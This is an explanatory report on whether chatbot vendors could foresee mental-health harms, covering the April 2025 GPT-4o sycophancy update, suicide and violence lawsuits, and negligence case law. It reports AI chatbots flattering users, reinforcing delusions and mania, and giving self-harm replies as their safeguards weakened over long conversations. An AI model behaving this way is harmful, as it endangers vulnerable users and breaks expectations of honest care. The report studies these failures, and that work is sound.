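In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in a federal court in Florida. It was the first widely reported lawsuit over a death linked to a companion chatbot. Garcia alleged that her 14-year-old son had become emotionally dependent on one of the platform's characters before he died by suicide in February 2024. The complaint did not prove these claims, but after it was filed, other vendors could no longer say that nobody had raised the possibility of such harm.

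### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness several times in the model's first year. The April 2025 update combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Besides the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings already mentioned, memory may have contributed, since the company had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases.

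OpenAI's usual checks of the update gave little sign of trouble. Results generally looked good on automated tests of areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. Safety tests focused on malicious users but included some questions about suicide and health. OpenAI then tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but no launch test measured it. OpenAI also had researchers studying emotional reliance, but their work was not part of the launch process.

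A trial that records whether users like a model is poorly suited to detecting this kind of harm. Suppose OpenAI had tested the update on 10,000 people for a week. By its later estimate of 0.07%, about seven of them would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the update had made all seven worse while the other 9,993 enjoyed the flattery, the average rating would still have gone up.

OpenAI asks expert staff to spend time talking to each new model, in what it calls "vibe checks". Some thought the updated model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, though the testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update despite these concerns because users in the trial had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

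The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon reported that ChatGPT was supporting delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

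In that first explanation, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer one on 2 May, it conceded that the testers had noticed something important and promised to let behaviour problems block future launches, even when it had no metric for them. It also said it had learned how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. Such use may well have grown, but OpenAI's system card had discussed emotional reliance nine months before.

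Sycophancy was a recognised but unmeasured risk, in the terms used earlier. OpenAI had not foreseen how much this combination of changes would increase it. The company did not report whether the update had harmed anyone.

### What OpenAI admitted later

A few months after the rollback, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, though it called such cases rare. On 26 August 2025, it said in a statement that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. It gave an example in which ChatGPT correctly suggests a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, gives an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules. It also described a user who feels invincible after two nights without sleep, and wrote that ChatGPT might not recognise the danger and could subtly reinforce the belief by responding with curiosity.

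OpenAI said it had learned about the weakness in long conversations "over time", without giving a date. The date is disputed in a lawsuit that Matthew and Maria Raine filed on the day the statement appeared. Their 16-year-old son Adam had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI cut the planned safety testing for GPT-4o from months to one week, and that it learned of the weakness either during that testing or in the following months.

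The complaint's best evidence about testing comes from OpenAI's own GPT-5 system card of August 2025. According to the complaint, the card reports that GPT-4o scored 100% on single requests for self-harm instructions but 73.5% in conversations of several turns. If the complaint reports these figures correctly, they suggest how much a short test could miss. They do not show that OpenAI had run the longer test before it released GPT-4o, and the longer test may also have been harder in other ways.

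The Raines make another, weaker allegation about ChatGPT's guidelines. They say the guidelines required it to refuse any discussion of suicide from 2022 until May 2024, when OpenAI told it to stay in the conversation to keep users engaged. But the 2022 guideline they quote covers only content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. In the 2024 version, OpenAI also told the model to offer crisis resources and encourage people to seek support. Either way, OpenAI was aware of the danger to suicidal users by early 2023, when it says it began training its models to refuse to give self-harm instructions.

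In OpenAI's later tests, its newer model, GPT-5, responded as the company wanted in only 27% of conversations about psychosis or mania before an update in October 2025, and in 92% afterwards, according to heise's *ChatGPT*. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the figure for emotional dependence rose from 50% to 97%. OpenAI had released GPT-5 only that August, which suggests that once the company had a test for the problem, it could correct much of it quickly, at least on these deliberately difficult cases.

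The Decoder also mentions a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 that described interactions with real people as competition for ChatGPT. The paper is evidence that OpenAI was commercially ambitious, but not that it knew ChatGPT was harming anyone.

When GPT-5.5 Instant was ChatGPT's default model, OpenAI reported that giving the model summaries of safety-related context had improved its safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. But the company still described recognising risks that become clear only over time as "a difficult, long-term challenge". In another update, published after a California court grouped several ChatGPT cases into one proceeding, OpenAI described new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

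In *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic also published unflattering findings about their company's chatbot. A vendor that publishes such findings will seem to have known more than one that kept quiet, so the public record is a poor guide to which companies knew more.

### What a careful vendor could have named

A vendor that followed the published record could have named the following harms by each date.

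| By | Kind of record | Harm a vendor could name | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Public research | Users believing that a chatbot understands them | Whether this does them lasting harm |
| January 2022 | Public research by company staff | Over-reliance, dangerous replies about suicide, encouragement of violence | How often these would happen in ordinary use |
| October 2023 | Public research, some of it by a vendor | Agreement with false beliefs, and delusions as a possible result | Whether anyone had become ill, and who was susceptible |
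| August 2024 | Company statement | Emotional dependence, with voice and memory as possible causes | The effects of months of use |
| October 2024 | Allegation | The suicide of a young user who was attached to a companion chatbot | Whether the chatbot contributed |
| May 2025 | Company statement | Sycophancy that affects users' mental health | How many people it harmed, and how much each training change contributed |
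| August 2025 | Company statement | Safeguards that weaken in long conversations | How long a conversation must be, and for which users |
| October 2025 | Company statement | Poor replies to users with possible psychosis or mania | How much illness the chatbot caused |

Published work had described all four kinds of harm by the end of 2023, although the warning about delusions was still a hypothesis. Vendors had much less information about how often the harms occurred. In October 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI released its first public estimates of how many users showed signs of crisis. The company was far better placed than outsiders to produce them.

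Nobody yet knows with much confidence who is susceptible. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, proposed that a user's existing vulnerabilities and habits interact with the model's sycophancy and factual errors, but called this mechanism provisional.

It was also unclear for years which design feature was responsible. Some early measurements had found sycophancy in models that had not yet been trained as assistants, so a vendor could reasonably doubt that user feedback was the main cause. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) helped to resolve this by testing 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. The tendency to abandon an answer when the user objects was largely absent before assistant training and present in every model that had been through it. The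 paper also identified a second form of sycophancy with a different origin, so no single change to training is likely to remove both.

### Why the warnings may look clearer now

Experiments have found that people who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was. They can also search thousands of pages for the sentences that proved relevant. The DeepMind catalogue that mentioned a suicidal patient also covered disinformation, fraud, malicious code and surveillance. A vendor reading it in 2021 could not have known which of these risks would need the most attention.

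Some dangers that vendors took seriously did not appear in the models they tested. OpenAI checked whether GPT-4o could replicate and sustain itself without human help, and the model failed in all 100 trials. In a separate study, the effect of talking to the model's voice version on people's political opinions had almost disappeared a week later. The passage on emotional reliance appeared alongside these and many other concerns.

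Research on sycophancy also did not address the harm directly. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed that research in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* and found that it did not evaluate how people perceive sycophancy. A vendor could have known that its model gave in to users on trivia questions without concluding that it would make anyone ill. Even after the first reports of chatbot-related delusions, Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* described a growing number of anecdotes and a lack of evidence.

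These points are strongest for the years up to 2023. They are less persuasive for the period after OpenAI itself had written about emotional reliance. OpenAI had surveyed more than 3,800 people for its research on political persuasion, so it could study a vague social risk on a large scale. The points are weakest for the April 2025 update, because OpenAI already had a rule against sycophancy and some testers had sensed a problem.

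Vendors could also easily have asked a psychiatrist to test their chatbots before launch by posing as a patient. For his 2025 editorial, Østergaard opened a free ChatGPT account and pretended to be manic or nearly manic. By its third reply, the chatbot was reinforcing his elated mood, and it later helped him promote a cryptocurrency based on astrology. Østergaard admits that he may have led it on, and one conversation cannot show how often this happens to real patients.

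## What does the law mean by a foreseeable harm?

Whether an injury was foreseeable depends on how much of it the defendant had to foresee. Judges worked out most of the answer in cases about fireworks, oil and paraffin lamps. They consider foreseeability at three points in a negligence claim.

### Duty, breach and remoteness

Zipursky (2009), in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*, calls the meaning of foreseeability "accordion-like". A judge may use foreseeability to decide whether a duty of care exists, by asking whether a general category of conduct, such as offering the public a chatbot that goes along with delusions, is likely enough to cause a certain kind of harm. A jury then uses it to decide whether the defendant breached the duty, by asking how large the risk looked beforehand and how burdensome it would have been to reduce. Foreseeability also helps to decide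 proximate cause, which is whether the harm was too remote.

For breach, many American courts rely on a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A defendant is careless if it skips a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the injury it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. The Restatement (Third) of Torts is a summary of American law by the American Law Institute, which courts may adopt or reject. It keeps Hand's balance but counts only the foreseeable likelihood and severity of harm, so a risk that came to light later does not make an earlier decision careless.

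Suppose a vendor with 100 million users could spend $2 million testing long conversations before a launch. Its staff could reasonably have estimated that the tests would prevent one serious injury for every 20 million users, or five in all, each causing a loss of $3 million. Skipping the tests would be careless because they would cost $2 million and prevent $15 million in losses, even though each user's risk was tiny. Juries seldom make such calculations, but the example shows why a vendor can breach its duty without knowing which users are in danger. Zipursky notes that the Restatement's drafters add that reasonable care sometimes includes finding out how likely an injury is.

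### The kind of harm, not its manner or extent

The best-known American case on foreseeability is the New York Court of Appeals' *Palsgraf v. Long Island R. R. Co.* (1928). Railway guards were helping a man onto a moving train when they knocked a parcel from his arms. The parcel was wrapped in newspaper, and nothing about it showed that it contained fireworks. The explosion knocked over scales many feet away, which injured Helen Palsgraf. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo concluded that even if the guards had wronged the man with the parcel, they had not wronged her, because nothing suggested a danger to someone standing so far away. "The risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed," he wrote. In dissent, Judge William Andrews argued that people owe a duty of care to the world at large, and that proximate cause should limit liability.

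Cardozo required a claimant to belong to a class of people whom the conduct visibly endangered, but he did not require the defendant to foresee exactly how the accident would happen. A chatbot's users plainly belong to such a class. Their relatives and neighbours are a harder case, and one that has already arisen. Ayanian's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged a man to kill his mother.

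In Britain, a 1921 decision called *Polemis* made careless defendants pay for all the direct consequences, however surprising. The Privy Council, which then heard appeals from Australian courts, rejected that rule in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961). The case is known as *The Wagon Mound*, after a ship whose crew spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf, fouled its slipways and later caught fire. The trial judge found that the defendant could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. The fouling was foreseeable, but the Privy Council decided that the wharf's owner could not use it to claim for the fire, because the damage had to be of a kind that a reasonable person should have foreseen.

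The owners of two ships damaged in the same fire also sued and won. In *Overseas Tankship v. Miller Steamship Co. (Wagon Mound No. 2)*, decided by the Privy Council in 1966, the evidence showed that a competent ship's engineer would have known of a slight risk of fire. That risk was enough for liability because the crew had no good reason to discharge the oil and could easily have stopped. The two results show how much foreseeability depends on the evidence the parties present. They also suggest that a vendor cannot ignore a grave danger merely because it is rare, if the vendor could prevent it at little expense.

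In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held the Post Office liable for a boy's burns even though experts agreed that nobody would have expected the explosion that caused them. Post Office workers in Edinburgh had gone for tea, leaving an open manhole under a tent with lit paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, went exploring, and a lamp fell into the hole. Its paraffin vaporised and exploded, badly burning the younger boy. The court reasoned that a child might foreseeably have burned himself with a lamp in some more ordinary way. Lord Reid described the lamp as "a known source of danger" that had behaved unpredictably, and Lord Pearce called the accident "but a variant of the foreseeable".

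Nine months later the Court of Appeal, with Lord Pearce sitting, went the other way in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963). A factory worker had knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a bath of molten cyanide at 800°C. Two men moved closer to see what had happened, and a minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned several people. Factories had used such covers for more than 20 years, and only experiments after the accident showed that extreme heat made the material release water, which turned to steam. The claimant argued that a splash from a falling cover was foreseeable and would have burned people too. The court refused to treat the eruption as a variant of a splash.

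Both claimants suffered burns, so the judges could have called the two harms the same kind. They seem to have distinguished them because the lamp was an obvious hazard, while nobody suspected the cover. The distinction is fine, and the case summary *Doughty v Turner Ltd* records that the Privy Council doubted the decision in 2004.

A vendor sued over a delusion that grew through weeks of individually harmless replies would want a court to follow *Doughty*. That comparison is plausible for the earliest chatbots, which were released before anyone had reported such a process. It became weaker once a psychiatrist warned of delusions and vendors measured sycophancy. Since OpenAI's 2025 statements, the product looks much more like the lamp in *Hughes*.

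The extent of the harm does not have to be foreseeable. Under the eggshell-skull rule, a defendant must take the victim as it finds them. In *Smith v Leech Brain* (1962), molten metal burned a worker's precancerous lip, and he later died of cancer. His employer was liable for the death because it should have foreseen the burn. By the same reasoning, a vendor whose carelessness would foreseeably have harmed an ordinary user could owe full damages to a user whose hidden vulnerability made the harm far worse. But the rule does not help the user prove that the vendor was careless.

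Courts have also long treated mental injury as separate from physical injury. In *The Wagon Mound*, the court approved an earlier judge's statement that liability for shock requires foreseeable injury by shock, though English law has since relaxed this for people who were themselves in physical danger. In the United States, the Restatement's ordinary duty covers risks of physical harm, and narrower rules apply to purely emotional harm. Suicide and violence are physical harms, so a user who becomes dependent on a chatbot, or is deluded for three months but physically unhurt, may have a harder case than a bereaved family, no matter how foreseeable the injury was.

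### California and the Third Restatement

California law matters most for now because many chatbot lawsuits are there. The state's Civil Code makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, and courts make exceptions only for clear reasons of public policy. In *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), the California Supreme Court listed the factors courts should weigh when considering an exception: the foreseeability of the harm, the certainty of the injury, how closely the conduct and the injury are connected, moral blame, the prevention of future harm, the burden on the defendant and the community, and the availability of insurance.

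The California Supreme Court's *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011) explains how specifically a harm must be foreseeable for a duty to exist. A Ralphs truck driver had stopped beside a motorway to eat a snack, about 16 feet from the traffic, in an area reserved for emergencies. Adelelmo Cabral died when his pickup veered off the road at high speed and hit the trailer. The jury put 90% of the fault on Cabral and 10% on the truck driver. Ralphs argued that it owed no duty because nothing made a collision likely at that spot.

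The California Supreme Court disagreed. To decide whether there is a duty, a judge asks whether the "category of negligent conduct" is likely enough to lead to the kind of harm that occurred, and vehicles do sometimes leave motorways and hit vehicles parked beside them. The exact distance from the road, and whether Cabral fell asleep or was ill, were matters for the jury when it assessed fault. The court also cited with approval an earlier decision that rejected describing a risk in an "ultra-specific manner". *Cabral* therefore largely rules out the argument that a chatbot vendor owed no duty because it could not have predicted a particular reply, although the same facts may still help the vendor show that it took reasonable care.

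Foreseeability can also limit who is owed a duty. In *Kesner* (2016), a case about asbestos that workers carried home on their clothes, the California Supreme Court held that employers owed a duty to members of a worker's household, whose contact with the dust was foreseeably regular and intense, but to nobody outside it. A court could similarly limit a chatbot vendor's duty, for instance to people who use the chatbot and not to those affected only through a user.

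The Restatement would remove foreseeability from the duty question. It argues that foreseeability depends on the facts of each case and so belongs to the jury, and that a judge who wants to deny a duty should openly give a reason of policy or principle. The California Supreme Court has acknowledged that its own law differs. A California judge could in theory dismiss a chatbot claim because a whole category of harm was unforeseeable, while a judge following the Restatement would need another reason, such as the danger that liability would lead vendors to stop answering distressed users.

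For proximate cause, the Restatement (Third) of Torts replaces foreseeability with a "risk standard", under which a defendant is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made its conduct careless. In one example, a father gives his child a loaded gun, and the child drops it on someone's foot. The injury is foreseeable, since children drop things, but the father is not liable for it because he was careless in risking that the gun would go off. Likewise, suppose a vendor carelessly weakened its chatbot's suicide safeguards, and a user who had stayed up all night chatting with it about films crashed a car the next morning. Even if the crash was foreseeable, the vendor would not be liable for it under this standard, because the crash had nothing to do with the safeguards.

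The Iowa Supreme Court adopted both changes in *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (2009). A storm had blown parts of a dismantled trampoline from a garden onto a road, where a motorist swerved to avoid them and crashed. According to the Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *Iowa Supreme Court Adopts “Risk Standard” For Determining Proximate Cause*, the trial court had dismissed the case because it thought nobody could have foreseen the trampoline ending up there. The Iowa Supreme Court sent the case back for a jury to decide, since a jury could find that leaving large, light objects loose near a road was dangerous precisely because the wind might move them.

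### Suicide and crimes by other people

In the most serious chatbot cases, someone acts between the chatbot's reply and the injury. Courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that broke the chain of causation, even if the defendant had been careless. This rule has two main exceptions.

A defendant may be liable for a suicide if its carelessness produced the mental state that led to it. In *Tate v. Canonico* (1960), a California appeal court accepted this where an injury had caused an uncontrollable impulse, but not where the person could still have resisted. The House of Lords was more generous to claimants in *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008). Thomas Corr was badly injured by a machine at work, became severely depressed, and died by suicide almost six years after the accident. The judges held his employer liable because they considered suicide a foreseeable consequence of severe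 depression.

The other exception covers anyone who has taken charge of a vulnerable person, as a psychiatric hospital or prison does. Suicide is one of the dangers their duty exists to prevent, so they cannot use it as an excuse. *Cabral* applied the same logic to road accidents. An officer who stops a car in a dangerous place cannot blame the next careless driver, because the risk of careless drivers is what made the place dangerous.

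Outside such relationships, knowing about a danger does not usually create a duty to prevent it. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a 24-year-old man who died by suicide sued the pastors who had counselled him. The California Supreme Court held that the pastors had no duty to refer him to a professional, even if they knew he was at risk. The Restatement also says that even highly foreseeable harm does not oblige a bystander to help.

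A vendor's duty may therefore depend largely on whether its chatbot made matters worse or only failed to help. Vendors can argue that, like the pastors, they at most failed to help. Claimants can answer that the chatbot's replies added to the danger, in which case the ordinary duty of care applies and no special relationship is needed. The chat logs described earlier contain both encouragement of self-harm and failures to discourage it.

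Courts treat harm from other people's crimes similarly. In a 1954 case that *Cabral* discusses, a driver who had left the key in her car was not liable when a thief stole it and injured someone, because people ordinarily have no duty to control others. But businesses do have a duty to protect their customers against foreseeable criminal attacks, as the California Supreme Court explained in *Morris v. De La Torre* (2005), a case about a restaurant. In a 1997 decision, the court said that a duty to take burdensome precautions may require a high degree of foreseeability, while a duty to take less burdensome ones may require less.

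The most far-reaching exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Tatiana Tarasoff's parents alleged that a patient had told a university psychologist he intended to kill her. Campus police briefly detained the patient and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that therapists who conclude, or by the standards of their profession should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger to another person must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That might mean warning the victim or calling the police.

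Psychiatrists had objected that they could not reliably predict violence. The court replied that it required only the skill that members of the profession ordinarily have, not perfection. Therapists could therefore have a duty even though individual patients were hard to predict. But *Tarasoff* rests on the relationship between a therapist and a patient, and it assumes that a professional has assessed the person. A chatbot vendor has the user's messages but no such relationship in the traditional sense, and its software may wrongly flag a great many people. The California legislature later limited therapists' liability for failing to protect others to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. If a court extended the duty to vendors with the same limit, the duty would cover an explicit threat against a named person but not a user who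 was slowly growing more paranoid.

### One death at four levels of description

A hypothetical case shows how much can depend on wording. By September 2025, a user who had lost their job had been talking to a general-purpose chatbot most evenings for six weeks. In the first week, it suggested a crisis line. By the sixth, it was agreeing that nothing would improve, and one night, after such a reply, the user died by suicide.

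| Description of the death | Foreseeable by September 2025? | Effect of using this description |
|---|---|---|
| A user comes to harm | Yes, as with almost any product | The test excludes nothing |
| A suicidal user dies after a chatbot reinforces their despair | Yes, since researchers and vendors had described dangerous replies to suicidal users | The dispute moves to whether the vendor took reasonable care |
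| A user with no known psychiatric history dies after safeguards weaken over six weeks | Arguable, since OpenAI had described the weakening but not how long it took or whom it affected | The answer depends on the date and on the vendor's own records |
| This user dies on this night after this sentence | No, since the software chose the words partly by chance | No vendor could ever be liable |

All four descriptions are true, and each side will prefer the one that helps its case. The date of the death matters most for the second and third. If the death had happened in January 2023, the second would probably still have described a known danger, because DeepMind's catalogue of risks already included a dangerous reply about suicide. It would be much harder to show that the third did, because ChatGPT still lost track of long conversations and no vendor had publicly described safeguards that weakened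 over weeks.

Even if the family proved that the death was foreseeable, they would still have to prove breach and causation. Ayanian expects the negligence claims already filed to depend largely on causation.

### Does any principle fix the right level?

In the classic cases, Helen Palsgraf and the owner of the Sydney wharf lost, so it is not enough that the defendant could foresee some harm to someone. The boy in Edinburgh won, so the defendant does not have to foresee every detail. Some scholars doubt that legal reasoning alone can settle where the line falls between these extremes. Merrills writes in *Policy and Remoteness* that it is difficult to imagine a clearer example of a policy decision than *The Wagon Mound*.

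Defenders of the risk standard think that the reason the conduct was careless determines how generally to describe the harm. The Restatement tells courts to list the harms that could lead a jury to call the conduct careless, and then check whether the claimant's injury is among them. Zipursky supports a version of this standard based on the idea that carelessness is always a wrong towards particular people.

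Under this standard, a useful rule of thumb is to include a detail of the hypothetical death only if it would have changed what a careful vendor did. A careful vendor would have tested how its chatbot responds to despair whether or not users had lost their jobs, so the description can omit the job loss. It needs to include the six weeks, because a vendor that tested only short conversations would have missed the problem. This suggests a description between the second and third: a suicidal user dies after safeguards weaken in a long conversation.

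Hurd and Moore (2002), in *Negligence in the Air*, reject this approach. They argue that conduct is careless because of all its risks together, so nobody can isolate a single risk that made it careless. Suppose a test would cost $1 million and would prevent expected losses of $400,000 each from suicide, delusions and dependence. Skipping the test is careless because the total is $1.2 million, but no single risk would have justified the expense, so a court could not find the one that made the vendor careless. Hurd and Moore also object that the standard lets blameworthy defendants avoid paying for harms they caused.

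The Restatement partly answers this by referring to a range of harms rather than a single one, and all three would fall within that range. But someone still has to decide how to describe the harms in it, such as whether "delusions" includes mania in a previously healthy user or whether that is a separate harm. In a close case, that choice can determine who wins.

A legislature can reduce the problem by naming the harm a law is meant to prevent. Hurd and Moore trace the modern approach partly to *Gorris v. Scott* (1874). A shipowner had broken a law requiring separate pens for animals, and a storm washed the claimant's sheep overboard. Pens might have saved the sheep, but the claimant lost because Parliament had required pens to prevent disease. If a law required chatbots to have safeguards against suicide, a suicide would be easy to classify. The law would be less help to a user who became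 deluded, even if the missing safeguard would have protected them too.

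## Does the argument that nobody could have foreseen the harm succeed?

When a user has come to harm, a vendor can argue as follows:

1. Nobody could have predicted the particular reply that preceded the injury.
2. Nobody can have a duty to prevent what nobody can predict.
3. In any case, the user's illness, misuse of the chatbot or own decision came between the reply and the injury.

The first two premises together imply that the vendor was not careless. The point about illness, misuse and choice is a separate defence, which could succeed even if the vendor was careless.

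### How OpenAI has used the argument

In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit by Adam Raine's parents, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. It listed "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT among the possible causes, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*. OpenAI said Adam had broken its rules by using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, using it for self-harm and getting around its safety measures. According to the filing, as reported in Metz's *In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen’s death*, Adam had told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

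Most of these points concern Adam's health and conduct. OpenAI argues more directly that it could not have foreseen the harm when users have attacked other people. In September 2026 it asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. OpenAI has also asked for lawsuits over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, to be dismissed. In those cases it denies having the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

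Claimants allege that the harm was foreseeable. Jacob Irwin, who is suing OpenAI over his own delusions, alleges that the company cut short its safety testing and that the harm was "not a glitch or an unforeseen edge case" (Tech Justice Law Project, *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, 2025). Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the Florida shooting, alleges that OpenAI "should have realized" where the gunman's messages were leading (LegalReader, *Family of FSU Shooting Victim Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). In another case, over a user's suicide, the claimants refer to "known or knowable" dangers of dependency, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). "Should have realized" and "knowable" are allegations of constructive knowledge, so these claimants do not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI actually knew.

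### Predicting the kind of harm

Negligence depends on whether the vendor could have foreseen the kind of harm, even though vendors are right that nobody can predict the particular reply. A vendor can expect its chatbot to fail suicidal users at a certain rate without knowing which of them will get the bad replies.

The legal scholar Ryan Calo gave an example of an unforeseeable kind of harm in *Is the Law Ready for Driverless Cars?* (2018). A self-driving car's software adjusts itself to save fuel, and one adjustment kills a household while the car is parked overnight. The designers had thought about crashes, but nothing had led them to consider a danger from a parked car. A chatbot that endorses a manic user's beliefs is different, because a psychiatrist and several AI researchers had described the factors that contribute to that harm by late 2023.

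Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects AI developers to argue that the path from their product to an injury was too new or obscure to foresee. Abungu would have courts ask instead whether that category of harm was foreseeable. The article concerns autonomous agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, but the reasoning applies to chatbots too. It cites two other legal scholars, Gabriel Weil and Maarten Herbosch, who reach similar conclusions. It also cites a group led by Matthew van der Merwe that finds it unclear how courts will decide. California courts already consider categories of harm when they decide whether a duty exists, so the developers' argument is weaker there.

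Andrew Selbst raised a harder problem in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020). A doctor may know that an AI tool makes mistakes and still be unable to tell which of its outputs are wrong, so the knowledge is of little use. A chatbot's vendor is in a better position because it doesn't have to catch each bad reply. It can make bad replies rarer for everyone by changing what training rewards, restricting what the memory stores or making the safeguards hold up in longer conversations.

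### Releasing a product that nobody fully understands

People can sometimes have a duty to prevent harm that nobody can predict. A driver in thick fog has to slow down because they cannot predict where a stopped car will be. Similarly, someone who has reason to suspect a danger may have to take care because they know so little about it.

For manufacturers, taking care can include testing their products. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court heard the case of Clarence Borel, who had installed asbestos insulation for more than 30 years and developed two fatal lung diseases. The manufacturers argued that for much of that time they could not have foreseen the danger to insulation workers. The court held them to the knowledge of an expert in their field, which meant they had to keep up with the research and test their own products. The evidence suggested that none of them had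 ever tested how their products affected the workers who installed them. Borel won under strict liability, but the duty to warn him still depended on what the manufacturers could reasonably have foreseen.

*Borel* does not require a company to discover dangers that could not have been found. Scientists had linked asbestos to lung disease decades before the case, so the manufacturers had a strong reason to investigate. By the same reasoning, someone suing a chatbot vendor would have to show that the vendor had reason to suspect a danger and that a reasonable test would have revealed it. That should be fairly easy to show for a chatbot that encourages mania, since Østergaard got ChatGPT to do so by its third reply. If a chatbot's safeguards weaken only after weeks of use, the claimant would have to show that the vendor should have run much longer tests.

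Abungu goes further, arguing that developers made AI unpredictable. Developers often choose accuracy and efficiency over systems that people can understand, which Abungu, following Selbst and two co-authors, calls "abstraction choices". On this view, it would be unfair to let developers escape liability because of a problem they created. This seems too strong for language models in general, since nobody knows how to build an equally capable chatbot whose replies its makers can predict, and the only alternative was not to release one. The argument is more persuasive for approval-based training, stored memory and very long conversations, which vendors could have left out or introduced more slowly.

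Joshi's complaint against OpenAI also lists "unpredictable failure modes" among ChatGPT's hazards, according to *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026). If courts accept this, a vendor that says it cannot predict what its chatbot will do is admitting part of the claim against it.

This approach could discourage vendors from investigating. Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, points out that ordinary people cannot foresee harmful AI behaviour by instinct. Developers could often foresee it with enough time and resources, but they have little incentive to try. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the threat of liability can discourage them from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. Constructive knowledge only partly solves this problem, because a claimant may struggle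 to prove what the vendor would have found by testing, especially if the vendor has since withdrawn the model.

Rane proposes that courts start with presumptions about how unpredictable and dangerous AI behaviour is. Developers could rebut them by publishing full analyses of how their models behave and by having independent testers examine a representative sample of real uses. Ramakrishnan proposes that a jury be able to find a developer careless, without further evidence of what the developer did wrong, if its model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong or clearly falls short of what people can legitimately expect. Under either proposal, a vendor would benefit less from not knowing about a risk. Ramakrishnan nevertheless concludes that liability alone is inadequate and that governments urgently need to regulate advanced AI before it causes harm.

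### When is more testing reasonable?

Learned Hand's formula requires the probability of harm, and vendors can object that they do not know it. But a rough range is often enough to show that they should have tested.

Suppose a vendor is about to add long-term memory to its chatbot. Its staff expect this to cause two serious injuries, but they think there is a one-in-five chance that it will cause 50. Each injury would be a loss of $3 million. A safeguard that prevented all the injuries would cost $40 million, including the value of the help users would lose because the chatbot became more cautious. A $2 million test would show in advance whether to expect two injuries or 50.

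| Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Release without the safeguard | 0.8 × $6m + 0.2 × $150m = $34.8m |
| Add the safeguard immediately | $40m |
| Test first, and add the safeguard only if the test predicts 50 injuries | $2m + 0.8 × $6m + 0.2 × $40m = $14.8m |

The vendor could argue that it had no duty to add the safeguard, because $40 million is more than the $34.8 million in losses that it expected. But testing first would have saved $20 million compared with releasing the memory feature as it was. A vendor that would otherwise release without the safeguard should test first if

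C < p × (H − B)

where C is the cost of the test, p is the chance of the bad outcome, H is the loss if it happens, and B is the burden of the safeguard. Here $2 million is far less than 0.2 × $110 million, or $22 million. Even if the staff had put the chance of 50 injuries at one in 50, the test would still have been worth its cost.

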